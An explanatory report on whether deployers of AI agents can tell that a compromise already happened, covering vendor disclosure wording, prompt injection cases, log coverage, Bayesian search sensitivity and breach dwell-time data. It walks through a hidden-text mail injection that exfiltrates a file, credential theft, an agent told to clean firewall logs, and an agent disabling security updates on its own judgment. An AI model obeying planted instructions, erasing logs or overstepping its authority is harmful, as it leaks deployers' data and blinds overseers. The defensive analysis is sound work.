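# Can deployers of autonomous agents know whether a compromise has already happened?

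## What it means for an agent to be compromised, and who holds the records

Software companies often say there is "no evidence of exploitation" when they announce a security flaw in one of their products. Exploitation means that someone has used the flaw against a real target, not just that the flaw exists or that a researcher has demonstrated it. The phrase now also appears in announcements about AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools such as mail, files, a web browser or a command line (a "shell"), with little or no human approval of each step. The deployer is the organisation that runs an agent for its own staff or customers. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the product, and where it also runs the product, it holds many of the records that the deployer would need to check the vendor's claims.

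In a typical case from January 2026, ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, disclosed a flaw in its AI platform that could have let someone impersonate a legitimate user without logging in. On 30 October 2025, the company had fixed most of the systems it hosts. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then. Red Hot Cyber quotes the company as saying it was "not aware of any instances of this issue being exploited" against its customers.

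### Three claims behind one phrase

A company may say it has no evidence of exploitation because it never looked, and the statement is true even if the company never opened its logs or has deleted them. It may also have looked and found nothing, in which case the statement's value depends on which records it searched, over what period, and how likely the search was to find a compromise if there had been one. Or it may mean that no exploitation happened, which is a stronger claim because it is about events rather than the company's knowledge, and is the one customers care about. ServiceNow's wording is compatible with either of the first two claims, but ServiceNow does not assert the third.

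Microsoft went further in June 2025 when discussing EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security had found and named in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the flaw so that the company could deal with it "before our customers were impacted". Taken literally, this means that no customer was attacked. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim found the flaw in January and that Microsoft took five months to fix it, so the assurance has to cover all of those months. In the statement, the spokesperson did not mention any search for attacks during that time.

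It is easy to mistake a lack of evidence of attacks for a lack of attacks. In June 2026, The Next Web wrote that Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, a later Copilot flaw, before anyone exploited it, and in the same sentence that the company says there is no evidence of malicious use. The first claim is an inference from the second, which is what Microsoft reported.

Official vulnerability databases also blur the difference between having no evidence of exploitation and having evidence that none occurred. The EchoLeak entry in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws, carries the label "Exploitation: none", which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assigned on 14 June 2025, three days after publication. In the guide to its labels, CISA (2022) defines "none" as no evidence of active exploitation and no public demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. The scheme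 deliberately has no value for "unknown"; when analysts do not know, they choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. A flaw that nobody investigated can therefore get the same label as one that somebody investigated thoroughly without result. The labelling is also somewhat circular, because the first source CISA lists for evidence of exploitation is the vendor's own notice. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, which explains the scheme behind the labels, describes the value as a measure of how much evidence currently exists, open to change whenever new evidence arises, so "none" was not designed to be a finding about the past.

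### One run of a mail assistant

Knowing how an agent works helps show what evidence a compromise could leave. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, lists an agent's parts as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory, and a workflow for planning. The software that connects these parts is called the harness. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. When a message arrives, the harness builds a context from the chat history and the list of permitted tools, and passes it to the model. If the model's output calls for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or fails.

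Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant with access to their mail and to the company's files. A run might go like this.

1. An employee types an instruction: summarise this morning's unread mail.
2. The assistant fetches the messages. One comes from an outsider. Below an ordinary question about an invoice it contains white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find the latest pricing plan, summarise it, and send the summary to an address outside the company.
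3. The harness puts the employee's request and the messages into a single text and passes it to the model. The model's output is a request to open the pricing plan.
4. The harness carries out this tool call with the employee's permissions, and the contents of the file come back as the result.
5. On the next turns of the cycle the model writes a summary of the plan and calls the mail tool to send it. It then produces the digest of the morning's mail that the employee wanted, without mentioning the other message.

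*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a very similar attack as its example. The attack works only because the agent can read text from strangers, access private data, and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the attack but make the assistant less useful.

### Routes to compromise

A compromise occurs when an agent, its credentials or its tools are used for actions that nobody entitled to authorise them had authorised. The mail assistant incident was a prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent.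 A database engine treats the instructions in a query differently from the data, so programmers can make sure that an attacker's data never runs as an instruction. A language model doesn't make this distinction, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from a single stretch of text, and the outsider's sentence is as much a part of that text as the employee's. David C thinks developers may never fully solve the problem, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that somebody with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them.

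Flaws of this kind are not rare. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day on agent products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) traces every attack in the first fifteen reports to prompt injection. A year later the firm Zenity Labs showed that an outsider could plant instructions in the public enquiry forms that feed Salesforce's customer database. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack needed no click or stolen password. Once a Salesforce agent processed the record during normal work, the planted text could direct it to extract account data. The form entry could presumably sit in the database for some time before that happened. Memory lengthens the delay further, because an agent can keep acting on a planted falsehood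 long after its source has gone, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Investigators may therefore have to look well before the day of the harmful action.

Stolen credentials are another route to compromise. Agents prove their identity to other services with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers can steal these where organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A thief who presents the mail assistant's token directly to the file service bypasses the model. The transcript, the saved record of the agent's run, would then show nothing wrong, because the agent never ran. Attackers can also forge a command instead of stealing a token. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser.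 Another browser extension could fake the user's click with six lines of code and set off one of nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's mail, because the assistant did not check whether a click was real.

An attacker can also work through a poisoned tool or software package. A malicious tool can run harmful code, and it can inject instructions because its output goes straight into the model's context. A related weakness affected Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building chatbots. Researchers at Varonis found that somebody with basic permissions could insert code into one agent and, because all the agents in a project shared one environment, might take control of the rest, copy chat logs and steal credentials. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), the attack was nearly undetectable through Google's cloud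 logs, which is presumably why the researchers told users to inspect the inserted code by hand as well as review their audit logs.

Finally, an agent can exceed its authority without an attacker. The six agencies give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a system running, and which turns off security updates because they require restarts. The mail assistant might likewise send the pricing plan to a customer because that seemed a helpful way to answer a question. There would be no hidden text or stolen token, so a search for signs of a known attack would find nothing.

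### Who holds the records

The mail assistant's run could leave at least five records. Who holds them depends on the product and on who hosts each part. In a common arrangement, the assistant runs in the vendor's cloud and calls a model from a separate provider.

| Record | What it would contain in the example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and model output | The employee's request, the text of the messages, the model's replies | Vendor; model provider, if it keeps them |
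| Retrieved email | The outsider's message, including the white text | Deployer, through its mail system |
| Tool calls and results | The request to open the plan; the request to send the summary, with the address | Vendor |
| File service's access log | The file, the time, and the account that opened it | Outside service that stores the files; deployer, as far as the service shares it |
| Outbound network record | A connection or message leaving for an outside address | Deployer or vendor, depending on whose network carried it |

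The deployer is best placed to judge whether the outgoing message was legitimate, since it knows its own customers and secrets, but it may never see the text that went into the model. The vendor can see that text and the tool calls, but it can infer little from an unfamiliar address because assistants routinely send mail to unfamiliar addresses. The file service's records show which account opened the plan, but not why. The model provider processes the decisive text and may then discard it, often at the customer's request. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced an option for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Customers have good reasons to want that, but if someone describes a new kind of attack in December, there may be little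 text from September to search again. Intrusions often come to light only weeks or months after they begin.

Some of the records may never exist. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research carried out two authorised break-in tests on proprietary agent products in 2025. They found that logs did not always include the agent's internal activity, meaning its sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. Ordinary system logs would still record what the agent did to the computers around it. But in commercial products one run can spread over several machines and services, so somebody has to piece together even a complete set of logs. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. David C also recommends paying attention to failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several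 attempts to get an injection right.

An agent's permissions can also allow it to alter evidence of a compromise. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. One safeguard is to use tamper-evident logs, which make later changes detectable.

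### Why the harmful action looks ordinary

Most of the records in the example are unremarkable individually. The employee was allowed to open the pricing plan, and the assistant opened it with the employee's permissions. The outgoing message came from the employee's real account through the company's real mail system. There were no failed passwords or program crashes. The six agencies describe the same effect in a story about a purchasing agent. An attacker who controls a minor tool uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the system acts under a trusted identity, its audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

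The developers of the products the IBM team tested had relied on existing cloud monitoring to catch anomalies, but it did not flag the testers' activity because that activity came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. Data can also leave through trusted channels. With SearchLeak, it left through Microsoft's own Bing service, and The Next Web notes that a filter that checks the reputation of web addresses would let through a link to microsoft.com. In one of Rehberger's demonstrations, Claude Code leaked data through routine network look-up commands that its makers had approved in advance, so the user saw no permission request.

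Even inspecting the malicious email may not reveal the attack. Eykholt and colleagues attacked an assistant that fixes software bugs by hiding instructions in the formatting of a bug report. The model would process them, but a person reading the page saw only blank space. In EchoLeak, according to Goldman, the assistant also concealed the source of its instructions, so the user could not trace what had happened.

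A mismatch between records reveals the mail assistant's compromise. The employee asked for a digest of the morning's mail, but the assistant also sent a summary of the pricing plan to a stranger. Anyone who could compare the prompt with the tool calls could notice this quickly. Staff at the file service could search its access log in good faith and see nothing unusual, because the log would show a permitted read by an account that reads files every day.

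## What a search that finds nothing can prove

The sensitivity of a search is the probability that it would find a compromise if one had happened. Vets and doctors have used this measure for decades to decide what to conclude when a country's cattle all test negative, or when a new operation has had no complications so far.

### From a clean search to a probability

Suppose that 1,000 companies run the same flawed agent, and that attackers compromised 100 of them before the vendor fixed the flaw. Each company then searches its records with a sensitivity of 28%. Of the 100 compromised companies, 28 find the compromise and 72 find nothing. The 900 uncompromised companies also find nothing. So 972 companies have a clean search, and 72 of them, or 7.4%, were compromised. A clean search therefore lowers a company's chance of having been compromised only from 10% to 7.4%. With a sensitivity of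 95%, the search would miss only 5 of the 100, and the chance after a clean search would be 5 in 905, or about 0.55%.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *p* is the probability of a compromise before the search (the prior) and *s* is the sensitivity, then

P(compromise, given a clean search) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

The numerator is the probability that a compromise happened and the search missed it. The denominator adds the probability that no compromise happened, which gives the total probability that the search finds nothing.

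| Prior | After a clean search with *s* = 0.28 | After a clean search with *s* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 42% | 4.8% |

The formula assumes no false alarms, so a company with no compromise always gets a clean search. Vets usually assume the same when they try to show that a country is free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*. Where a disease is absent or rare, somebody follows up every positive test until they have confirmed it or shown it to be false. Without that follow-up, the assumption is less reasonable. A company that fully investigates every odd tool call can use the formula as it stands. If a company's staff instead dismiss the calls they can't explain, they will probably dismiss some real compromises too, and the search will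 be less sensitive than it looks.

By the formula, a clean search is some evidence of absence whenever *s* is above zero, despite the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. But it can be very weak evidence. One measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a clean search is without a compromise than with one. The philosopher Elliott Sober defines the strength of evidence by this ratio, though he notes that other measures would require other definitions. For a clean search the ratio is 1/(1 − *s*), which is about 1.4 when *s* is 0.28 and 20 when *s* is 0.95.

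The ratio doesn't depend on the prior. A vendor and its customers may disagree about how likely an attack was, which depends on how long the flaw was open, how many people knew of it, and how attractive the targets were. They can still agree on how much the search should change their estimates. Customers can choose their own *p* but usually need the vendor to tell them *s*.

### What sensitivity is made of

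A search finds a compromise only if the harmful action left a record (coverage), the record still exists (retention), and the searcher realises what it shows (recognition). Vets break down disease surveys in a similar way, using a diagram called a scenario tree. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, which applied the method to Swiss cattle, describes the tree as following a single farm through every factor that affects whether it is infected and whether the survey detects the infection.

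Suppose four out of five of an agent's actions leave a record, so coverage is 0.8. The flaw was open for 100 days, and the company searches on the last day but keeps its logs for only 70 days. The record of a harmful action taken on a random day in that period therefore has a 0.7 chance of still being on file. Staff who read the record of a compromise recognise it half the time. The search's sensitivity is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. None of the three figures is very low, but their product is the sensitivity of the search that lowered a 10% prior only to 7.4%.

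Incomplete coverage is normal for agents. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that missing or detached logs are a structural feature of realistic deployments.

If investigators recognised every compromise in the records, *s* would rise to 0.56 and the chance of a compromise after a clean search would fall to 4.7%. More reading couldn't lower it further, because the remaining compromises aren't in the records.

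Repeating a search has the same limit, and it often adds less than one might expect. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a stool test that detected 90% of bowel cancers. If a second test were independent of the first, the two together would detect 99%. The review describes correlated results as more plausible, which would make the true figure lower. Similarly, an attack that fooled one reader of a transcript may well fool the next. A repeat can still be worthwhile, as Anthropic found when it searched its agents' past runs again.

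### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the three figures is correct only if they are independent and each describes compromises rather than the agent's activity in general.

The coverage figure of 0.8 was an average over all the agent's actions, but attackers don't choose actions at random. An attacker who knows that the agent's browser leaves no log will use the browser, so coverage for that attacker is zero. If a third of attackers do this, average coverage of compromises falls to about 0.53 and *s* to 0.19. The chance of a compromise after a clean search is then 8.3%.

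The factors can also be correlated. A long, clumsy attack with many failed tool calls is both more likely to leave a record and easier to recognise. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the correction for a rule that counts an animal as infected only when both tests are positive. The rule's sensitivity is the product of the two tests' sensitivities plus the covariance between the tests, which measures how far they tend to detect the same infected animals.

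Suppose half of all compromises are loud. Of these, 90% leave a record that survives, and staff recognise 90% of those records. For the quiet half, the figures are 22% and 10%. The averages are the same as before (0.56 for a surviving record, 0.5 for recognition), but *s* is now about 0.42 instead of 0.28. The improvement comes entirely from the loud attacks. The search finds only about 2% of the quiet ones, so a missed compromise is about five times as likely to be quiet as loud.

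Dependence can also lower the search's sensitivity, for example when staff learn to recognise a new kind of attack only after the oldest records are gone.

According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers commonly assume that tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other. Customers have the same problem when a vendor publishes only an average figure for logging, because they can't tell from it whether logging failures are independent.

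### Reading a random sample of runs

A company with millions of agent runs may not be able to read them all closely, so it might read a random sample. Let π be the share of all runs that are compromised. A random run is clean with probability 1 − π, so *n* random runs are all clean with probability (1 − π)^*n*. The usual upper bound on π is the value at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives this bound exactly as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Unless the sample is small, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

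This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. At the time, surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Researchers now use the same reasoning to test AI systems. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 test episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a system fails less than 5% of the time.

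If a company reads 3,000 random runs and finds them all clean, the upper bound on the rate of bad runs is about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 bad runs in a million. The true number may be far lower. For a small firm with only 30 clean runs, the upper bound is about 10%, which is probably much too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately conservative bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends being "candid" instead, which means putting all the available information into a prior and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

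The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every compromised run in the sample. If the reader recognises only a share *s* of them, the reader flags a random run with probability π*s*. A clean sample therefore limits π*s* to 3/*n*, and π itself to 3/(*n*·*s*). For 3,000 runs, the bound doubles to 0.2% when *s* = 0.5 and rises to 0.36% when *s* = 0.28. If the company draws its sample from saved transcripts, *s* is just the recognition rate, but the bound does not cover runs with no saved transcript.

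Compromised runs may also come in clusters. If an attacker plants a message in one customer's mailbox, many of that customer's runs could go wrong while everyone else's are fine. Testing cows from the same herd raises a similar problem, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for it by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of animals tested in each herd and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are. If the 3,000 runs came from 100 customers with 30 runs each, and ρ were 0.1, they would count as only about 770 independent runs, and the bound would rise to 0.39%.

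A random sample will almost certainly miss a single targeted attack. If one run in a million is compromised, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Deployers would do better to start with the riskiest runs, such as those in which the agent read a stranger's message and then sent something out. Meletis and colleagues describe the veterinary equivalent, testing the animals most likely to be infected. The rule of three doesn't apply directly to such a sample, because the sample isn't random.

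### When a compromised run and an honest run look the same

No search of an agent's records can find a compromise that leaves exactly the same records as an honest run. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this with a simple model in which an agent may send messages only with valid permission. In one possible history, the agent sends two permitted messages and logs both. In another, it also sends a third message without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both. Saying either that the agent followed the rule or that it broke the rule would be wrong for one of the histories, so the reader can safely conclude only that the log can't settle the question.

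*Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) calls a fault undiagnosable if a system can produce the same sequence of observable actions with the fault and without it.

In the Bayes calculation, recognition is zero for a compromise of this kind, so *s* is zero and the search doesn't change the probability. The same can happen when the records aren't identical. If a particular record is equally likely to come from an honest run or a compromised one, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it isn't evidence either way. In the mail assistant example, the file service's log has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because the assistant opens files every day.

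Signing a log protects the entries it contains, but Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures can't rule out an action that was never logged. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent. They gave its harness a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one so that later changes can be detected. They then made the harness write false records as it ran, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Records can also lose content without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though the records looked complete.

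How far this limits a real investigation depends on who controls the log. In the model used by Zhao and colleagues, the agent and the team that runs it can leave out any action. That assumption fits an outsider who has no reason to trust them. A deployer that runs its own logging software, and knows that the agent can't interfere with it, has good reason to trust the log more. The proof is also about verdicts that are never wrong, while most people will accept one that is probably right. But the extra confidence has to come from what the deployer knows about the logging software, because the log itself would look the same whether or not actions had been left out.

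### Why a narrow claim can be nearly certain

A record that the agent doesn't write can distinguish the two histories. If all outgoing mail passes through a gateway that another team runs, the third message appears in the gateway's log. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model and compared it with the harness's records. On one set of runs, this comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no alarms on 84 unaltered records.

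With records like these, a company can be very confident in a limited claim. Suppose it claims that its assistant sent no mail to outside addresses in March, and that all mail must pass through the gateway, the agent can't alter the gateway's log, and the log is complete. Coverage and retention are then close to 1, and a computer can do the recognition by comparing addresses. If *s* is 0.999, a prior of 10% falls to about 0.01%. The company doesn't need the rule of three, because it has checked every message instead of a sample. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglaries. Reports of no burglary from 99% of a town's population are much better evidence that none happened than the same reports from only 10%.

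A clean search can sometimes prove a negative. Meletis and colleagues say that absolute proof of freedom from a disease is impossible, because it would mean testing every animal with a perfect test. But one company's mail for one month is a much smaller population than a country's cattle, and a computer can check all of it. A clean result would show only that the agent sent no outside mail that month. The agent could still have leaked data through a web request or copied it to a shared folder.

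### A ladder of claims

Before vets look for a disease, they have to settle what counts as a case, which population and period the survey covers, and the lowest rate of infection it is designed to detect, according to Meletis and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues ask that claims about agents state the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The table ranks claims about compromise from weakest to strongest, and each claim must also state everything required of the ones above it.

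| Claim | What the company must state | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "We are not aware of any compromise." | The date, and whether anyone searched | Very little, since the sensitivity may be zero |
| "We searched and found no compromise." | The period, the systems and the records searched | There is some evidence of absence, of unknown strength |
| "We searched, and would have found 80% of compromises of this kind." | The method, the sensitivity and how the company measured it; for a sample, its size and how the company chose it | A probability of compromise, given the reader's own prior, or an upper bound on the share of bad runs |
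| "The agent did not do this particular thing on this system." | Who wrote the records, and why no such action could have escaped them | Near-certainty about that action, and nothing about others |
| "No compromise happened." | The same for every way of misusing the agent, its credentials or its tools | Near-certainty about all of them, if the company really has the evidence |

ServiceNow's statement that it was "not aware of any instances" belongs in the top row. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Many companies could count how many runs their agents made and over how many days. To know how thorough its search was, a company has to measure it, which it can do by planting test attacks and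 counting how many the search finds.

Deployers probably cannot establish the claim in the bottom row for any agent with broad access to mail, files and the web. European law has dropped a claim of this kind for scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats with a long incubation period and no test for live animals. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that a 2013 regulation replaced the idea of a "scrapie-free" country with that of one with negligible risk.

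## What investigations of ordinary breaches show about delay and lost evidence

Security firms have far more experience with ordinary computer break-ins than with compromised AI agents. Several publish yearly figures on how long intruders went unnoticed and who noticed them. These figures give rough estimates of how often victims detect an intrusion themselves and how often the records are gone by the time anyone looks. Those two rates determine how far a deployer can trust a search that finds no compromise.

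### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that organisations hire to investigate break-ins, has published statistics from its investigations since 2010. Its *M-Trends 2026* report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days an attacker was present before anyone detected the intrusion, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 but down from 416 in 2011.

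The median varied widely by type of attacker. It was 9 days for ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. It was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government. Spies and fake employees need to stay hidden as long as they can, while ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid.

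Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders such as the police or a security company told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%, typically in a ransom note. The median dwell time was 9 days when victims discovered the breach themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them (a chart in the same report gives 26).

In nearly half of these cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from somebody else. Until then, it could have truthfully said that it had no evidence of a compromise. If we use 52% as a crude estimate of the share of intrusions that everyday monitoring catches, a month without alarms would lower a 10% prior probability of compromise only to about 5%. The true share is probably lower, because the 52% leaves out intrusions that nobody found. But a company that searches for one particular flaw after its disclosure knows what to look for, and could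 do better than everyday monitoring.

A company that searches before the disclosure has no such advantage. In September 2025, criminals emailed organisations to say that they had stolen documents from their Oracle E-Business Suite, a widely used business software package. Mandiant then found successful break-ins from August and attempts from July, possibly made before Oracle knew of the flaw. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before the software's maker released a fix. A prompt fix is therefore poor evidence that nobody got in earlier, although the average presumably covers only flaws known to have been exploited and so doesn't show that attackers reach most flaws first.

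### What 90 days of logs leave of a 393-day intrusion

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a system. A suspected Chinese espionage group, which Mandiant calls UNC6201, installed it on appliances that can't run normal security software. The group used valid passwords, probably captured on those appliances, to reach the servers that host an organisation's virtual machines. It copied the virtual machines that stored passwords and read the copies while they were switched off, so the security software inside them never raised an alarm.

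Intruders in BRICKSTORM cases went undetected for an average of 393 days, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. If one of these organisations discovers an intrusion on day 393 and copies its logs the same day, the first 303 days, or 77% of the intrusion, are missing, including the day the intruder got in. If it takes three weeks to stop the automatic deletion, it keeps logs from only 69 days of the intrusion, or 18%.

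The table repeats the calculation for other retention periods. Its last column estimates how many intrusions began before the oldest surviving log entry, based on Mandiant's breakdown of dwell times for all its 2025 cases.

| Retention | Share of a 393-day intrusion still on file | Share of all 2025 cases whose start is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% | 38% |
| 90 days | 23% | Between 12% and 38% |
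| 180 days | 46% | About 12% |
| 360 days | 92% | About 6% |

The range for a 90-day log is wide because Mandiant groups together all cases lasting from 31 days to six months. Espionage cases, however, lasted a median of 122 days, so more than half began before the start of a 90-day log.

Some organisations keep logs for 360 days. Those logs would cover all of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion except the first 33 days. The missing days are probably the most important because they include the initial break-in, and an organisation that doesn't know how an intruder got in can't be confident that it has closed the way in.

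An intruder who is still active on the day of the search will usually have left traces in the recent logs, if the system keeps any. In that case, short retention mostly prevents investigators from learning how the intrusion began and what the intruder took. When the harmful act is already over, short retention can hide the whole incident. If a mail assistant obeyed a hidden instruction once, 120 days ago, a 90-day log contains no trace of it. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, so a customer with 90-day logs who searched on the day of the fix could have checked only about the last 60% of that period.

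According to Mandiant, security software on laptops and servers often keeps its alerts for 180 days or more, but its detailed record of activity for only 7 to 30 days. If researchers describe a new kind of attack after that record has been deleted, an organisation can still search its old alerts. But it won't find an attack that triggered no alert at the time, even if the deleted record would have revealed it.

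### Records that never existed, or that the intruder removed

Keeping records longer can't help if none were made. Routers and the gateways that let staff connect from home often can't run monitoring software, and they have little storage. Kutscher (2026) writes in Mandiant's announcement of its *M-Trends 2026* findings that this often leaves security teams with few traces to confirm that an attacker was there. The full report adds that there may also be too few to confirm that anyone successfully exploited a flaw. A search of such a device is about as likely to find no evidence of exploitation whether or not exploitation occurred, so that result has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

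Even when logs exist, they may not distinguish compromised machines from uncompromised ones. One of Mandiant's clients had set up its network so that all traffic from one part to the cloud appeared to come from a single address. Investigators knew that some machines in that part were compromised, but they couldn't tell which traffic came from them. Agents that share an access token would cause the same problem.

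Some intruders destroy the records. One suspected state-sponsored group, which went undetected for several years, deleted entries from login and audit logs and altered the timestamps of files it had touched. It also deleted its malware after starting it, so that it remained only in the computer's memory. Mandiant saw attackers removing traces of some kind in about a quarter of its cases, and the real share could be higher because thorough removal is hard to detect. In a ransomware case, the attackers encrypted the network logs along with the servers, which made it much harder to work out what data they had stolen. Mandiant recommends sending copies of logs to a central store immediately and raising an alarm if any source stops sending them.

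Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. It labels the other 60% "no observed data theft", which does not rule out theft. Victims without records may have to assume the worst case, and the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns that they may have to disclose it too.

The same gap in the logs can therefore lead to opposite announcements. A company that knows an intruder got in may have to tell its customers that all their data could have been taken, while a company that doesn't know whether anybody got in can say it has seen no evidence of exploitation.

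### How the samples differ

Other large datasets define and collect their cases differently, which changes the results a great deal. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, where an incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. Verizon counts more than 22,000 of these as breaches, meaning that disclosure of data to an unauthorised party was confirmed, not just possible. An organisation that can't tell from its logs whether data left may therefore have an incident without a breach, and better logging could increase the number of recorded breaches.

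Ransomware appears in 48% of Verizon's breaches but in only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Much of this difference probably comes from the samples. Verizon gathers data in bulk on ransomware gangs and public extortion campaigns, and acknowledges that this may overrepresent ransomware. Mandiant counts only cases that its own staff investigated. The two agree much more closely on how often intruders get in through software flaws, which accounted for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's analysis and 32% of Mandiant's cases with a known cause.

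IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach Report* relies on interviews with organisations that have had a breach. In the 2025 edition, these organisations took an average of 241 days to identify and contain one. This is compatible with Mandiant's median of 14 days because IBM's figure is a mean and includes the time spent containing the breach. A few very long intrusions can raise a mean well above the median. Even if every case in Mandiant's breakdown had the shortest dwell time in its group, the mean would be about 45 days, about three times the median.

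In the security firm Sophos's 2025 *Active Adversary Report*, the median dwell time fell from four days to two, mostly because the sample changed. Sophos had added cases from its monitoring service, whose customers already have analysts watching their systems around the clock. An organisation without such a service has no reason to expect to discover an intrusion within two days.

### The intrusions that nobody found

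Dwell time ends when an intrusion is discovered, so the statistics exclude undiscovered intrusions. A median of 14 days therefore does not directly measure how many intrusions stay hidden, or for how long.

Intrusions that are never found could make the true median much longer than the published one, and Mandiant's data cannot show how many there are. Suppose one intrusion in five is never found. For every 100 intrusions in Mandiant's sample, there are then 25 hidden ones, all of which count as longer than the rest. The median of the 125 is the 63rd shortest. Since 61.6% of Mandiant's cases were found within 30 days, the median for all intrusions would be just over 30 days, more than twice the published figure. If half of all intrusions were never found, the median would be at least as long as the longest case found.

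Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported and that many more are still unknown to their victims. In an appendix to its report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against treating the 48% figure for ransomware as their own chance of an attack. The figure is a share of breaches that succeeded, were noticed, and reached one of Verizon's contributors. The large sample gives it a margin of error of only 0.9 percentage points, but that margin covers only random variation and doesn't account for some kinds of breach being more likely to be missing than others.

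Two further biases tend to make dwell times look short. A report on 2025 cases can't include an intrusion that began in 2025 but is discovered in 2027. And Mandiant's breakdown counts from the first evidence of malicious activity, so if an organisation has deleted its early logs, the count may start months after the break-in. Investigators can sometimes date a break-in by other means, and presumably did so in many BRICKSTORM cases, since they could not otherwise have arrived at an average of 393 days.

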